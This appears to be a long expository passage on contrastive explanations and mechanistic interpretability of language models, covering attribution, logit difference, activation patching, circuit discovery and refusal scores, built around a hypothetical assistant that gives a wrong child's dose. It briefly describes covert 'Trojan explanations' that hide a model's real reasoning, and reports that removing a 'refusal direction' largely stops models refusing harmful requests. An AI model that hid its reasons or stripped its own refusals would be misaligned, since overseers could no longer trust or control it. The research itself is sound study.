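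Yin and Neubig first tested whether the methods could find the words that determine which form is grammatical. They used 12 types of sentence pair, covering five grammatical phenomena, from a collection called BLiMP. One pair is "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". An explanation of why the model chose "herself" rather than "himself" should point to "Katherine". They gave each explanation a score of 1 if it ranked the right word first, 1/2 if it ranked it second, and so on.

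Overall, the contrastive versions did better on both GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo. When GPT-2 had to make a pronoun agree in number with an earlier noun, ordinary erasure averaged 0.728 and contrastive erasure averaged 0.951. But the contrastive versions did worse on some types of pair. For agreement between words such as "that" and the noun straight after them, ordinary gradient × input scored 0.983 on GPT-2 and the contrastive version scored 0.603. Contrastive erasure scored 0.363, below the 0.449 for random scores.

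In those sentences the right word comes just before the noun. Ordinary attribution tends to favour the last word, so its success there was probably partly luck. For most of the methods, the contrastive version's advantage grew with the distance between the right word and the noun.

The second test was a user study with ten graduate students in machine learning. They saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed to which word GPT-2 had assigned the higher probability. Random guessing would have been right half the time. The study used 20 pairs of easily confused words, and each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten pairs, which gave 4,000 answers in all. For each pair, the student was randomly assigned to see one of four kinds of explanation or none. GPT-2's prediction was wrong on half of the items.

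| Explanation shown | Right guesses, all items | Right guesses, model wrong | Explanations users found useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The contrastive versions raised users' overall accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.050). Users liked contrastive erasure far more than ordinary erasure, but their guesses improved much less than their opinion of the method did. When the model was wrong, which is when an investigator would most want an explanation, users did little better than chance with any method.

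Yin and Neubig also grouped foils by their explanations. For each word in a set of common words, they took 500 sentences and worked out which input words GPT-2 used to choose that word over each of 10,000 foils. They then applied *k-means*, an algorithm that groups similar items. Foils that differed from the output in the same way tended to land in the same group. When the output was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". When it was "black", other colours formed one group, and words for race or nationality such as "Asian" and "Italian" formed another.

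When the output was a number, other numbers usually formed one group and non-numbers another. Words about counting or measuring, such as "age" and "least", helped the model choose a number rather than another kind of word. With foils grouped this way, an investigator may not need a separate explanation for every token in the vocabulary. In the dose example, "5" and "500" might fall into one group as foils for "50", and "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" into another. Two investigators whose foils belong to the same group should reach similar diagnoses.

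Both papers subtract the foil's score from the fact's, then trace the difference back to its sources. The models in these experiments are tiny by today's standards, but the idea carried over to larger ones. Researchers now trace the difference to components inside a model as well as to words in its input.

### When a highlighted word is not a cause

A high score for an input word does not prove that the word caused the output. Gradients describe what would happen if the numbers representing a word changed very slightly, but replacing one word with another is a much bigger change. Yin and Neubig acknowledge that gradients only approximate what erasure measures directly. They still used gradients to group foils because erasure requires another run of the model for every word, which would have taken too much computation.

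Erasure actually changes the input, so it gives better evidence of a cause. But a model may behave oddly when part of its input is missing just because it has never seen such an input. Jacovi and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing words with a special "mask" token and choosing a model that had seen such tokens in training. Erasing one word at a time can also miss a cause when two phrases, such as "my daughter" and "she's four", each show that the patient is a child.

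Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, found a subtler problem in systems that seem to avoid these difficulties. In these systems, one part of the model selects words from a text, and a second part makes a decision using only those words, so the selected words look like a complete explanation.

But the first part can pass on information without a reader noticing, for instance by selecting words near the start of a text for one answer and near the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a "Trojan explanation". To test whether it was possible, they trained another model to predict the decision from the positions of the selected words alone. On a set of film reviews, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, the model was right 69 per cent of the time for one system and 54 per cent for another. Jacovi and Goldberg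 point out that this shows the positions carried information about the decision, but does not prove that the systems used it.

The first part can also make the decision itself and then select words that will lead the second part to agree. One invented review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and says the writer was "only disappointed that it's so short". The first part might treat the mention of Iran as a sign that the review is negative but select only the word "disappointed". A reader would see a sensible reason and miss the prejudice behind the decision.

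Jacovi and Goldberg proposed reordering the steps so that the model first decides using the whole text. A separate step then selects words that support the decision, and a final check confirms that the model makes the same decision from those words alone. The selected words can then serve only as evidence for a decision the model has already made. Many selections could pass the check, so they use a foil to choose one that people will find informative.

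### Explaining whole responses

The methods so far explain the choice of a single label or token, but a harmful answer may run to several paragraphs. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, explain whole responses by looking for a small change to the prompt that produces a different kind of response. If $x_0$ is the original prompt and $x$ an edited one, their method tries to

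$$\text{minimise } f(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g\big(x_0, \text{LLM}(x_0), \text{LLM}(x)\big) \geq \delta$$

where $f$ measures how much the prompt has changed, $g$ scores how far the new response differs from the old one in some chosen respect, and $\delta$ is here a threshold for that score. The program hides a few words of the prompt, has another model fill the gap, runs the language model on the result and scores the response. It continues from the most promising edits until a response passes the threshold or the search reaches its limit.

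In one example, a model gave a guarded response when asked about the worst part of its job, but a more informative one when asked about the most important part. The word "worst" therefore helps explain the guarded response. This is causal evidence because the researchers changed the prompt and ran the model again. The method requires no access to the model's internals.

They tested the method on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using 500 prompts about moral questions. When the new response had to contradict the old one, the search succeeded for 58 to 71 per cent of prompts on the smaller model and 66 to 79 per cent on the larger one, depending on how many words it replaced at a time. When the new response only had to be less helpful, the search succeeded for 88 to 95 per cent of prompts.

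The researchers also asked the smaller model to edit the prompts itself to reverse its own response. A classifier judged that these edits produced a contradiction in only 12 to 15 per cent of cases, compared with 75 to 85 per cent for the search. The comparison somewhat favours the search, because it used a classifier of the same kind to choose its edits. Even so, the model was poor at identifying what would change its own answer.

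Luss and colleagues don't name a particular foil, but accept any response that scores highly enough. In the dose example, "5 mg" and "ask a pharmacist" might both count as contradicting "50 mg", although they need different diagnoses. The company could avoid this by supplying a score that is high only for the foil it has in mind.

Other researchers compare two complete, existing responses. They study *reward models*, which score responses so that training can favour the better ones. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) edits each response in a pair and records which edits reverse the reward model's preference and which do not. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to describe what made the preferred response score higher. It then adds the described feature to responses or removes it to check whether the scores change as predicted. On one reward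 model, its explanations passed the combined test 48.4 per cent of the time, compared with 35.6 per cent for GPT-4o's.

A company could use such methods to ask why its reward model gave a higher score to a reply that stated a dose than to one that declined. The answer would be about what training encouraged, but it would not show what led the assistant to write 50 mg on this occasion.

An easier method is to ask a language model for a contrastive explanation. *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?* (2025) did this with software tasks, asking the models that had written the responses to explain why one prompting method had worked better than another. But an explanation can make the contrast clear without being true of the model. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), a survey of explainability for language models, treats these as separate qualities and warns that plausible explanations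 can mislead when they do not reflect the model's reasoning.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes a way to test contrastive explanations. A language model chooses one of several candidates, then explains what a rejected candidate lacked. The researchers add the missing fact to that candidate's profile and ask the model to choose again. As a control, they add an unrelated sentence of about the same length to the same profile. They also add the missing fact to the profile of a candidate the model never mentioned, to check whether it would make any candidate more attractive. In one item from the study, adding the missing fact changed the model's choice, but adding the unrelated sentence did not.

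The same test would work on the dose. Suppose the search had found an adult page and a child's page, and the assistant said it had rejected the child's page because no author was named. If that was the real reason, adding an author to the child's page should make the assistant more likely to answer 5 mg, while adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length should not.

### Starting from what the user expected

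An explanation can cite a real cause and still use the wrong foil for the person reading it. Many methods choose the foil automatically, often taking the alternative closest to the model's output. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that this alternative may be unrelated to what the user was thinking. They predicted the user's likely mistake and used that as the foil.

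Participants in the study had to choose the best exercise for a fictional person from a list of seven. One such person was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted more muscle and more flexibility. The AI recommended pilates. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle, but that pilates was better for flexibility.

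To write these explanations, the system used one model of how an expert would score the exercises and another of how untrained people would. The first normally supplied the AI's recommendation and the second supplied the foil. The system then subtracted the foil's score from the recommendation's on each feature, such as intensity or flexibility, and mentioned only the features where the scores differed. GPT-4 turned the result into prose.

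The experiment included 628 people. Each completed five tasks alone, then 14 tasks with one kind of help or none, then five more alone. The table shows how well they did on the final five, adjusted for how well they did on the first five.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrastive, with a random foil | 41% |
| Contrastive, with the participant's own first answer as the foil | 43% |
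| Contrastive, with the predicted mistake as the foil | 47% |

People who saw the predicted mistake as the foil learned significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). Their advantage over people who saw a random foil was only marginally significant, so the evidence that the choice of foil mattered is weaker than the evidence that this kind of explanation helped. Using participants' own answers as the foil did not clearly beat ordinary explanations. Participants who had to answer first also reported feeling less competent and less in control than those who saw the predicted mistake.

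The study measured how well people learned to choose exercises, not whether they could work out why an AI had made an error. The researchers deliberately made the AI wrong in about 29 per cent of cases. In those cases, the AI recommended the mistake people were most likely to make, and the foil was their next most likely mistake, so the explanation compared two wrong answers and never mentioned the right one. The same problem could arise when someone investigates a harmful output. If the parent had expected 25 mg, explaining why the assistant said 50 mg rather than 25 mg would address the parent's question but would not reveal that both doses were too high.

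## Logit difference as a measure of preference between two tokens

The *logit difference* is the logit of the token the model produced minus the logit of the foil token. The attribution methods in the previous section divide essentially this quantity among the words of a prompt. Researchers also use it to trace a choice to parts inside the model. Calculating it requires a foil, and a different foil usually gives a different number.

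### Why it equals a ratio of probabilities

Call the fact token $a$ and the foil token $b$. The softmax formula divides both exponentials by the same sum, so that sum cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \frac{e^{z_a/T}}{e^{z_b/T}} = e^{(z_a - z_b)/T}$$

At a temperature of 1, taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = z_a - z_b$$

A difference of 0 means the two tokens are equally probable. At a difference of 1, the fact is about 2.7 times as probable as the foil, and at 3 it is about 20 times as probable. A negative difference means the foil is more probable.

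Adding the same amount $c$ to both logits does not change their difference, because $(z_a + c) - (z_b + c) = z_a - z_b$. Suppose part of the model makes it more likely to write a number by raising the logits of "50" and "5" equally. Both tokens become more likely at the expense of other tokens, but the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. By Lipton's difference condition too, that part does not explain why the model wrote "50" rather than "5".

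The measure applies to one step of a reply, so the investigator has to find the step where the fact and the foil first differ. If the model's vocabulary splits 500 into "50" and "0", the answers 50 mg and 500 mg begin with the same token, and the investigator should compare "mg" and "0" at the next step. The opposite problem arises when the fact begins with "50" and the foil is a refusal that begins with "I". The first tokens differ, but a preference for "I" isn't necessarily a preference for refusing, because "I would give 50 mg" also begins with "I".

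### Dividing the difference among a model's parts

Most language models are *transformers*. At each position in the text, a transformer has a list of numbers, the *residual stream*, that its components add to one after another. These components include *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier positions, and *MLP layers*, which process the information at a single position. The final vector $h$ is therefore the sum of the last token's initial vector and the vectors $h_c$ that the components added.

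As in the method of Jacovi and colleagues, the logit difference is the dot product of $h$ with $u$, the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. It therefore splits into one term for each component:

$$z_a - z_b = u\cdot h = \sum_c u\cdot h_c$$

*Direct attribution* calculates these terms by projecting each component's output onto $u$. The sum is not quite exact because most transformers rescale $h$ just before the last step by an amount that depends on all the components together. Investigators usually fix the scale at its value in the run they are studying.

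This additive structure is a reason to measure preferences in logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component can easily add 1 to a logit difference but cannot easily multiply the difference by 1.5 or raise a probability by 20 percentage points, because both of those effects depend on what the other components have done.

For the dose example, suppose that "50", "5", "500" and "I" (the start of "I can't help with that") are single tokens and that every other token has negligible probability. Five groups of components contribute to the logits. One group copies a 50 from the parent's message, which mentioned the strength printed on the packet. The last three columns show the logit of "50" minus the logit of each foil.

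| Source of the contribution | "50" | "5" | "500" | "I" | "50" minus "I" | "50" minus "5" | "50" minus "500" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness to answer | 3 | 3 | 3 | −2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Adult-dose association | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 copied from the prompt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalled child dose | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Caution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
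| **Total** | 6 | 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 1 |

Readiness to answer is the largest reason the model wrote "50" rather than declining. It contributes 5 to a net logit difference of 6, while caution reduces the difference. Readiness to answer contributes nothing to the preference for "50" over "5". For that preference, the adult-dose association contributes 2, and the model's recall of the child's dose reduces the net difference to 1.5. If the foil is "500", the copied number accounts for the whole difference of 1. All three diagnoses come from one run, and each would lead the company to examine a different part of the model.

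Removing the largest contribution may not change the outcome. Without the readiness to answer, "50" would still have a higher logit than "I", 3 to 2, and the model would still give the wrong dose most of the time. Removing the adult-dose association would put "5" ahead of "50", 4.5 to 4. A company could therefore get the right dose with a single change, but to get a refusal it would have to increase caution as well as reduce readiness.

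Direct attribution credits the component that adds to the logits, even if an earlier component supplied the information. Suppose an early attention head recognises a brand name and a later MLP layer responds by adding to the logit for the adult dose. The MLP layer gets credit for the full 2 and the head may get none, so finding the head takes an experiment.

### Activation patching and its two contrasts

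In *activation patching*, an investigator replaces an internal value in one run of a model with its value from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Run the model on a *clean* prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it on a *corrupted* prompt, which differs in some important respect.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output with the value saved from the clean run.

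If $LD$ is the logit difference, the score for that component is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the preference found in the clean run.

The "clean" prompt is the one that produces the behaviour under study, even when that behaviour is harmful. Suppose the parent used a brand name and the logit difference between "50" and "5" was 1.5. When the investigator substitutes the generic name, the difference is −1.5 and the model gives the right dose. Inserting one head's output from the brand-name run into the generic run raises the difference to 0.9. The head's score is (0.9 + 1.5) / (1.5 + 1.5) = 0.8, so its output alone can produce most of the brand name's effect.

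The procedure combines two contrasts, one between tokens and one between prompts. In Miller's terms, the contrast between tokens is counterfactual and concerns one situation, while the contrast between prompts is bi-factual and concerns two. The score of 0.8 helps explain why the model preferred "50" to "5" more strongly with the brand name than with the generic one. A component that favoured "50" by the same amount under both names would score about 0, although direct attribution would give it credit.

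Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that deal with the particular politician, but not those that establish that the answer is a country, since that is true for both prompts. Changing the comparison prompt can therefore change the diagnosis even if the two tokens stay the same, as a later section explains.

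The corrupted run does not always produce the foil. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its key words, but Zhang and Nanda point out that a noisy prompt has no well-defined answer of its own. They had to take a foil from a comparison in which they swapped one landmark for another, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in" and the right answer became "Rome". Only the landmark swap meets the earlier requirement that the comparison case should end in the foil outcome.

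Patching also works in the other direction, by inserting values from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that inserting clean values tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, whereas inserting corrupted values tests whether the component is necessary for it. If an output requires two components together, restoring either one alone has no effect, but disrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If each component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but disrupting one has no effect. An investigator who tries only one direction may therefore conclude that a real cause had no effect.

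### The Mary and John experiment

Much of what researchers know about these methods comes from a small task called *indirect object identification*. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, does this. They generated sentences from 15 templates and used the correct name ("Mary" in this example) as the fact and the repeated name ("John") as the foil.

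Over 100,000 sentences, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the other name in 99.3 per cent of them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports that an average difference of 3.5 corresponds to a probability ratio of about 33, so the model strongly favoured the right name over the other. Yet the mean probability of the right name was only 49 per cent, so much of the remaining probability must have gone to tokens that were neither name.

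*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small completed such prompts correctly 79.7 per cent of the time. The two studies used different prompts, but one would expect this gap if the model sometimes continued with a word such as "the". That would count as an error when the task is to produce "Mary", but it does not show whether the model preferred "Mary" to "John".

To find the heads that act directly on the output, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They let this change reach the logits without passing through other heads, a refinement called *path patching*. The three-name sentences give the model no reason to prefer either of the original names, so the baseline is no preference between them rather than a preference for "John".

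Replacing any of three heads greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads, called *name movers*, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check that they copy names in general, the team simulated full attention to one name at a time. The copied name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

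The team then looked for heads that influence the name movers and found two groups. One steers the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, and the other, further back, detects the repetition. Both act through other heads, so direct attribution alone would not have revealed their role. The complete circuit has 26 heads, which together find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains.

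Replacing either of two other heads, called *negative name movers*, instead increased the preference for "Mary", because on ordinary prompts these heads lower the score of the name they attend to. The team speculated that they help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The experiment also showed that removing a component can understate its importance. When the team disabled the name movers, other heads that normally do little took over the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in another model in which such backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution, so removing the original component would show only about 30 per cent of its usual effect.

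The circuit explains why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it writes a name at all, because a component that raises both names' logits equally has no effect on the logit difference. This suits the researchers' question, but explaining why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "the" would require a new analysis with "the" as the foil.

### Probability and other measures

The obvious alternative to the logit difference is the probability of the token that the model produced. Researchers also use its logarithm, or simply check whether the most probable token has changed. Another option is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how far one whole probability distribution is from another. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$ in the original run and $q_i$ after a change, the divergence is

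$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Here is what these measures give when one contribution disappears from the dose example:

| Contribution removed | Most probable token | Probability of "50" | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "50" | 0.63 | 0 |
| Readiness to answer | "50" | 0.51 | 0.20 |
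| Adult-dose association | "5" | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 50 copied from the prompt | "50" and "500" tie | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Recalled child dose | "50" | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Caution | "50" | 0.63 | 0.002 |

Removing the readiness to answer cuts the logit difference between "50" and declining from 6 to 1. The probability of "50" falls only from 0.63 to 0.51, because the logits of "5" and "500" fall by the same amount and both tokens remain less likely than "50". The probability of "I" rises about 120-fold, from 0.0016 to 0.19. A safety team that tracked only the probability of "50" would conclude that readiness mattered less than the adult-dose association and the copied number.

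Both probability and KL divergence rank the adult-dose association first, whatever the foil. They compare "50" with all the alternatives at once, and the alternatives that were already probable have the most influence. The model was very unlikely to decline, so whatever kept it from declining hardly affects either measure. Caution has almost no effect on these measures in the table, but it reduced the logit difference in favor of answering by 2. The company would want to know that caution was present but too weak to make the model decline.

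Probability also has a problem with scale. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logarithm of the probability has less of this problem, but it barely changes once the token is nearly certain. Neither measure distinguishes a component that raised the right answer from one that raised several answers together. Checking only the most probable token misses any effect too small to change which token ranks first, so in the dose example, removing readiness would appear to have no effect.

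When these measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. But they warn that it can rise simply because a replacement has damaged the model. In the brand-name experiment, the difference was 1.5 in the clean run and −1.5 in the corrupted one. If a replacement damages the model so badly that it gives every token the same score, the difference is 0 and the patching score is (0 + 1.5) / 3 = 0.5. The component then appears to restore half of the preference for "50", although the replacement only destroyed the preference for "5". Looking at the two logits or probabilities separately would reveal the mistake.

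Some questions have many foils. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which studies how models state their confidence by choosing one of ten levels, subtracts the average logit of the other nine levels from the logit of the chosen one. Averaging makes sense when the foils are of one kind, but it can obscure the causes when they differ. If the logits of "5", "500" and "I" are averaged as the foil for "50", readiness contributes 1.67, the adult-dose association 1.33 and the copied number 1. These look like three moderate causes, although each was the main cause for a different foil. Refusals can also begin with different tokens, so the refusal scores in the next section have to combine tokens too.

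KL divergence is useful for checking whether a change affected the model's output at all. It can't replace a foil, because it doesn't show which alternative gained probability.

### Searching for the circuit that gives the highest score

Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time over 500 prompts, swapping names to make the corrupted prompts. They found both negative name movers when they measured logit difference or KL divergence, but only one when they measured probability. This is probably because the right name already has a very low probability in a corrupted run, so a harmful head has little room to lower it further. With either probability or logit difference, they found no more than one of the three ordinary name movers, so patching single heads was a poor substitute for the original investigation.

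In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) present a program that works backwards from a model's output and deletes every connection whose removal has little effect on a chosen measure. When the program was used to keep the logit difference high, it did not find the negative name movers at any setting.

The two results are compatible. Zhang and Nanda looked for heads with an unusually large effect in either direction, so heads with large negative effects counted as discoveries. The program searched for circuits that maximised the preference for the right name, which favoured deleting heads that lowered it. Some of the smaller circuits it found had logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the whole model on the same prompts. Such a circuit misrepresents the model because its preference for the right name is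 much stronger than the model's.

Trying to match the model's own logit difference did not solve the problem. In one run of an early version of the program, the difference swung between 1.5 and 5.0. Whether such a rule keeps a component depends on whether the circuit's logit difference is above or below the target when the program reaches that component, so the result depends on the order in which the program considers the components.

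Conmy and colleagues came to prefer KL divergence, which counts any departure from the original output as a loss. They scored the program on how well it separated connections in the known Mary and John circuit from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The program scored 0.869 with KL divergence and 0.589 with the logit difference.

But with KL divergence, the program found the negative name movers only when the researchers set the threshold for deletion very low, and it then also kept many heads that the original study had not identified. The program also had trouble with a task in which a small model must complete the documentation of a piece of Python code with the right variable name. One circuit of 34 connections that it chose using KL divergence had a mean logit difference of −1.7, so on average the circuit preferred a wrong name. The full model's mean was 0.48. The circuit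 that people had worked out by hand did about as badly as the program's, at −1.6. An investigator who cares about one contrast should check it directly, even after using KL divergence to find the circuit.

Rounding can also make KL divergence fail. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that a computer sometimes rounds a token's tiny probability down to zero. If the original run gave that token a nonzero probability, the divergence becomes infinite.

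### When a percentage of a difference misleads

Once researchers have found a circuit, they test its *faithfulness*, or how closely it behaves like the whole model when they disable everything else. A common measure is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the model's. Wang and colleagues obtained 87 per cent for the Mary and John circuit.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small variations in method. (This is not the Miller who distinguished counterfactual from bi-factual questions.) Some reasonable versions gave scores above 100 per cent, and others gave scores below 0, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The median was well over 100 per cent when they disabled individual connections rather than whole heads and kept to the positions at which the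 circuit is supposed to operate. They consider that version the closest match to the original study's claims.

Even the order of the arithmetic mattered. The original study averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then calculated a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives much higher figures. Suppose the model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.3. The first method gives 3.9 / 4.1, or 95 per cent. The second averages 90 per cent and 300 per cent to get 195 per cent. On a few real prompts, Miller and colleagues found percentages in the tens of thousands.

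They also show that the question an investigator answers depends partly on the values used to replace the disabled parts. Replacing them with zeros removes the information that a name should come next, so a successful circuit has to include the components that supply it. Replacing them with averages from the three-name sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Answering "Why 'Mary' rather than 'John'?" therefore requires averages. An investigator who uses zeros also answers part of the question of why the model wrote a name at all, even though the logit difference compares the same two tokens.

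Wu and colleagues traced the most extreme scores for single prompts to a small denominator. Their version of faithfulness compares how much the preference changes between a corrupted prompt $x_0$ and a clean prompt $x_1$:

$$\Phi = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}}(x_1) - M_{\text{circuit}}(x_0)}{M_{\text{model}}(x_1) - M_{\text{model}}(x_0)}$$

Here $M$ is the measure of preference, either a logit difference or a difference in probabilities. A perfect circuit scores 1. If the two prompts produce nearly the same preference in the full model, the denominator is close to 0, so even a small discrepancy moves the score far from 1. For one sentence, a circuit with 31 connections scored about 0.27 away from 1, but some larger circuits were about 80 away.

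Prompts with a small denominator tended to have worse scores but a smaller actual gap between the circuit and the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the variation between prompts is harmless. Their conclusion addresses the extreme percentages but not the disagreement between methods that Miller and colleagues found, which also changed the typical score. For a near-even contrast, such as "50" against "500" in the dose example, an investigator would do better to report the gap in logits than a percentage.

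Circuit discovery also varies in ways that changing the formula cannot fix. Earlier research found that a leading method could choose noticeably different circuits for two samples of the same kind of sentence. Wu and colleagues reduced this variation with a better way of scoring connections, but rewording was a harder problem. When GPT-2 small had to make a verb agree with its noun, circuits for differently structured sentences fell into two groups with almost no overlap. In one case, a circuit found to encourage plural verbs in one sentence made the model favour singular verbs when applied to another. A component that explains "50" rather than "5" for the parent's wording may therefore be the wrong one to repair for another parent who asks the same thing in other words.

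## Explaining compliance rather than refusal

The company's safety team wants to know why the assistant gave a dose instead of refusing. Refusal is harder to measure as a foil than "5 mg" because many different replies count as refusals. Researchers either use one word to represent all refusals or compare complete replies.

### A score based on the first word

Early work on Llama-2-7b-chat, an assistant model that Meta released in 2023, used single words. The *refusal score* was the logit difference between two possible openings:

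$$\text{refusal score} = z_{\text{Sorry}} - z_{\text{Sure}}$$

The researchers wrote 16 requests for instructions on making something harmful and 16 on making something harmless, such as a pie. Only the name of the object varied. The score was high for the harmful requests and low for the harmless ones, with a clean separation between the groups.

They then used activation patching to insert internal values from a harmful request into a run on a harmless one, and looked for values that were enough to raise the score. Two of the results were predictable, since changing early values at the object's name amounts to changing the object, and changing late values at the last position amounts to changing the output. More surprisingly, there was also a strong effect at a token in the *chat template*, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends. After a patch there, the model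 declined to explain how to make a pie, on the grounds that pies were harmful or illegal. The patch kept the topic of the request the same and changed only how the model treated it.

Patching just six attention heads at that token produced a response between compliance and refusal. The model offered to help with the pie, warned that it could not provide a recipe involving drugs or underage labour, then suggested recipes. Doubling the six heads' contribution produced an outright refusal.

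*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) extended the idea to a range of chat models. For each model, it subtracted the average internal values on harmless requests from the average on harmful requests. Adding this vector to the model's internal values made it refuse harmless requests, and removing the vector largely stopped it from refusing harmful ones.

Both experiments can explain why a model refused one request and answered another. After an incident, however, the investigator usually needs to explain why the model answered a request it should have refused. The six heads that can make a model refuse to discuss pies may or may not be the ones that failed in that case. To find out, the investigator needs a similar harmful request that the same model did refuse.

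### What the first word leaves out

If an update taught the assistant to open its refusals with "Unfortunately" instead of "Sorry", its refusal score would fall even though it refused just as often. One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the tokens that commonly open a refusal. If the total is $P_R$, the *refusal log-odds* are

$$\log\frac{P_R}{1-P_R}$$

The natural log-odds of refusal are 0 when the probability of refusal is 50 per cent, and about 4.6 when it is 99 per cent. But this measure compares refusal with every other opening, so a model that starts producing gibberish would appear to have become more compliant.

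The reverse mistake is to count every harmless reply as a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes an automated audit of 200 non-harmful answers that smaller models gave in Chinese and Hindi. Only 40 per cent were genuine refusals, while 51.5 per cent were deflections over language or failed attempts to write a usable answer. Weak language skills could account for the latter group, so those replies provide little evidence about the models' safety training.

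Genuine refusals also differ from one another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a distinct internal direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Refusals based on safety or content policy resembled one another more than they resembled refusals based on a missing ability or an unclear request. If the company's foil is a safety refusal, comparing the 50 mg answer with a reply that asks for more details could point to the wrong mechanism.

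The first word also doesn't show whether the rest of the reply will comply, since an assistant can begin with "Sure" and decline two sentences later. A choice between two openings can also be a poor description of partial compliance, as with the reply about the pie and its odd warning.

### Comparing two whole replies

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, compare complete replies. Their method, Generative Causal Mediation, starts with two prompts that differ in one respect and the model's reply to each. In one pair for refusal, the user asks how to plant a flower in one prompt and how to plant a bomb in the other. For *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the user asks for a critique of the same haiku in both prompts, but claims to love it in one and to hate it in the other.

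Call the original prompt and its reply $p_o$ and $r_o$, and the contrasting prompt and reply $p_c$ and $r_c$. The program runs the model on the original prompt, but replaces the output of one attention head, $z_o$, with the output $z_c$ that the head had on the contrasting prompt. The head's score, or *indirect effect*, is

$$IE = \log \pi(r_c \mid p_o, z_o \leftarrow z_c) - \log \pi(r_o \mid p_o, z_o \leftarrow z_c)$$

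Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to a whole reply. It is the product of the reply's token probabilities, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it, so its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

Suppose that on the flower prompt the gardening instructions have a log-probability of −40 and the refusal has −60. Subtracting the instructions' log-probability from the refusal's gives −20. Patching one head changes the two figures to −44 and −52, which gives a score of −8. The instructions are still more likely than the refusal, but the patch has moved the difference 12 units towards refusal. The formula does not subtract the starting difference of −20, but that difference is the same for every head, so leaving it in does not affect their ranking.

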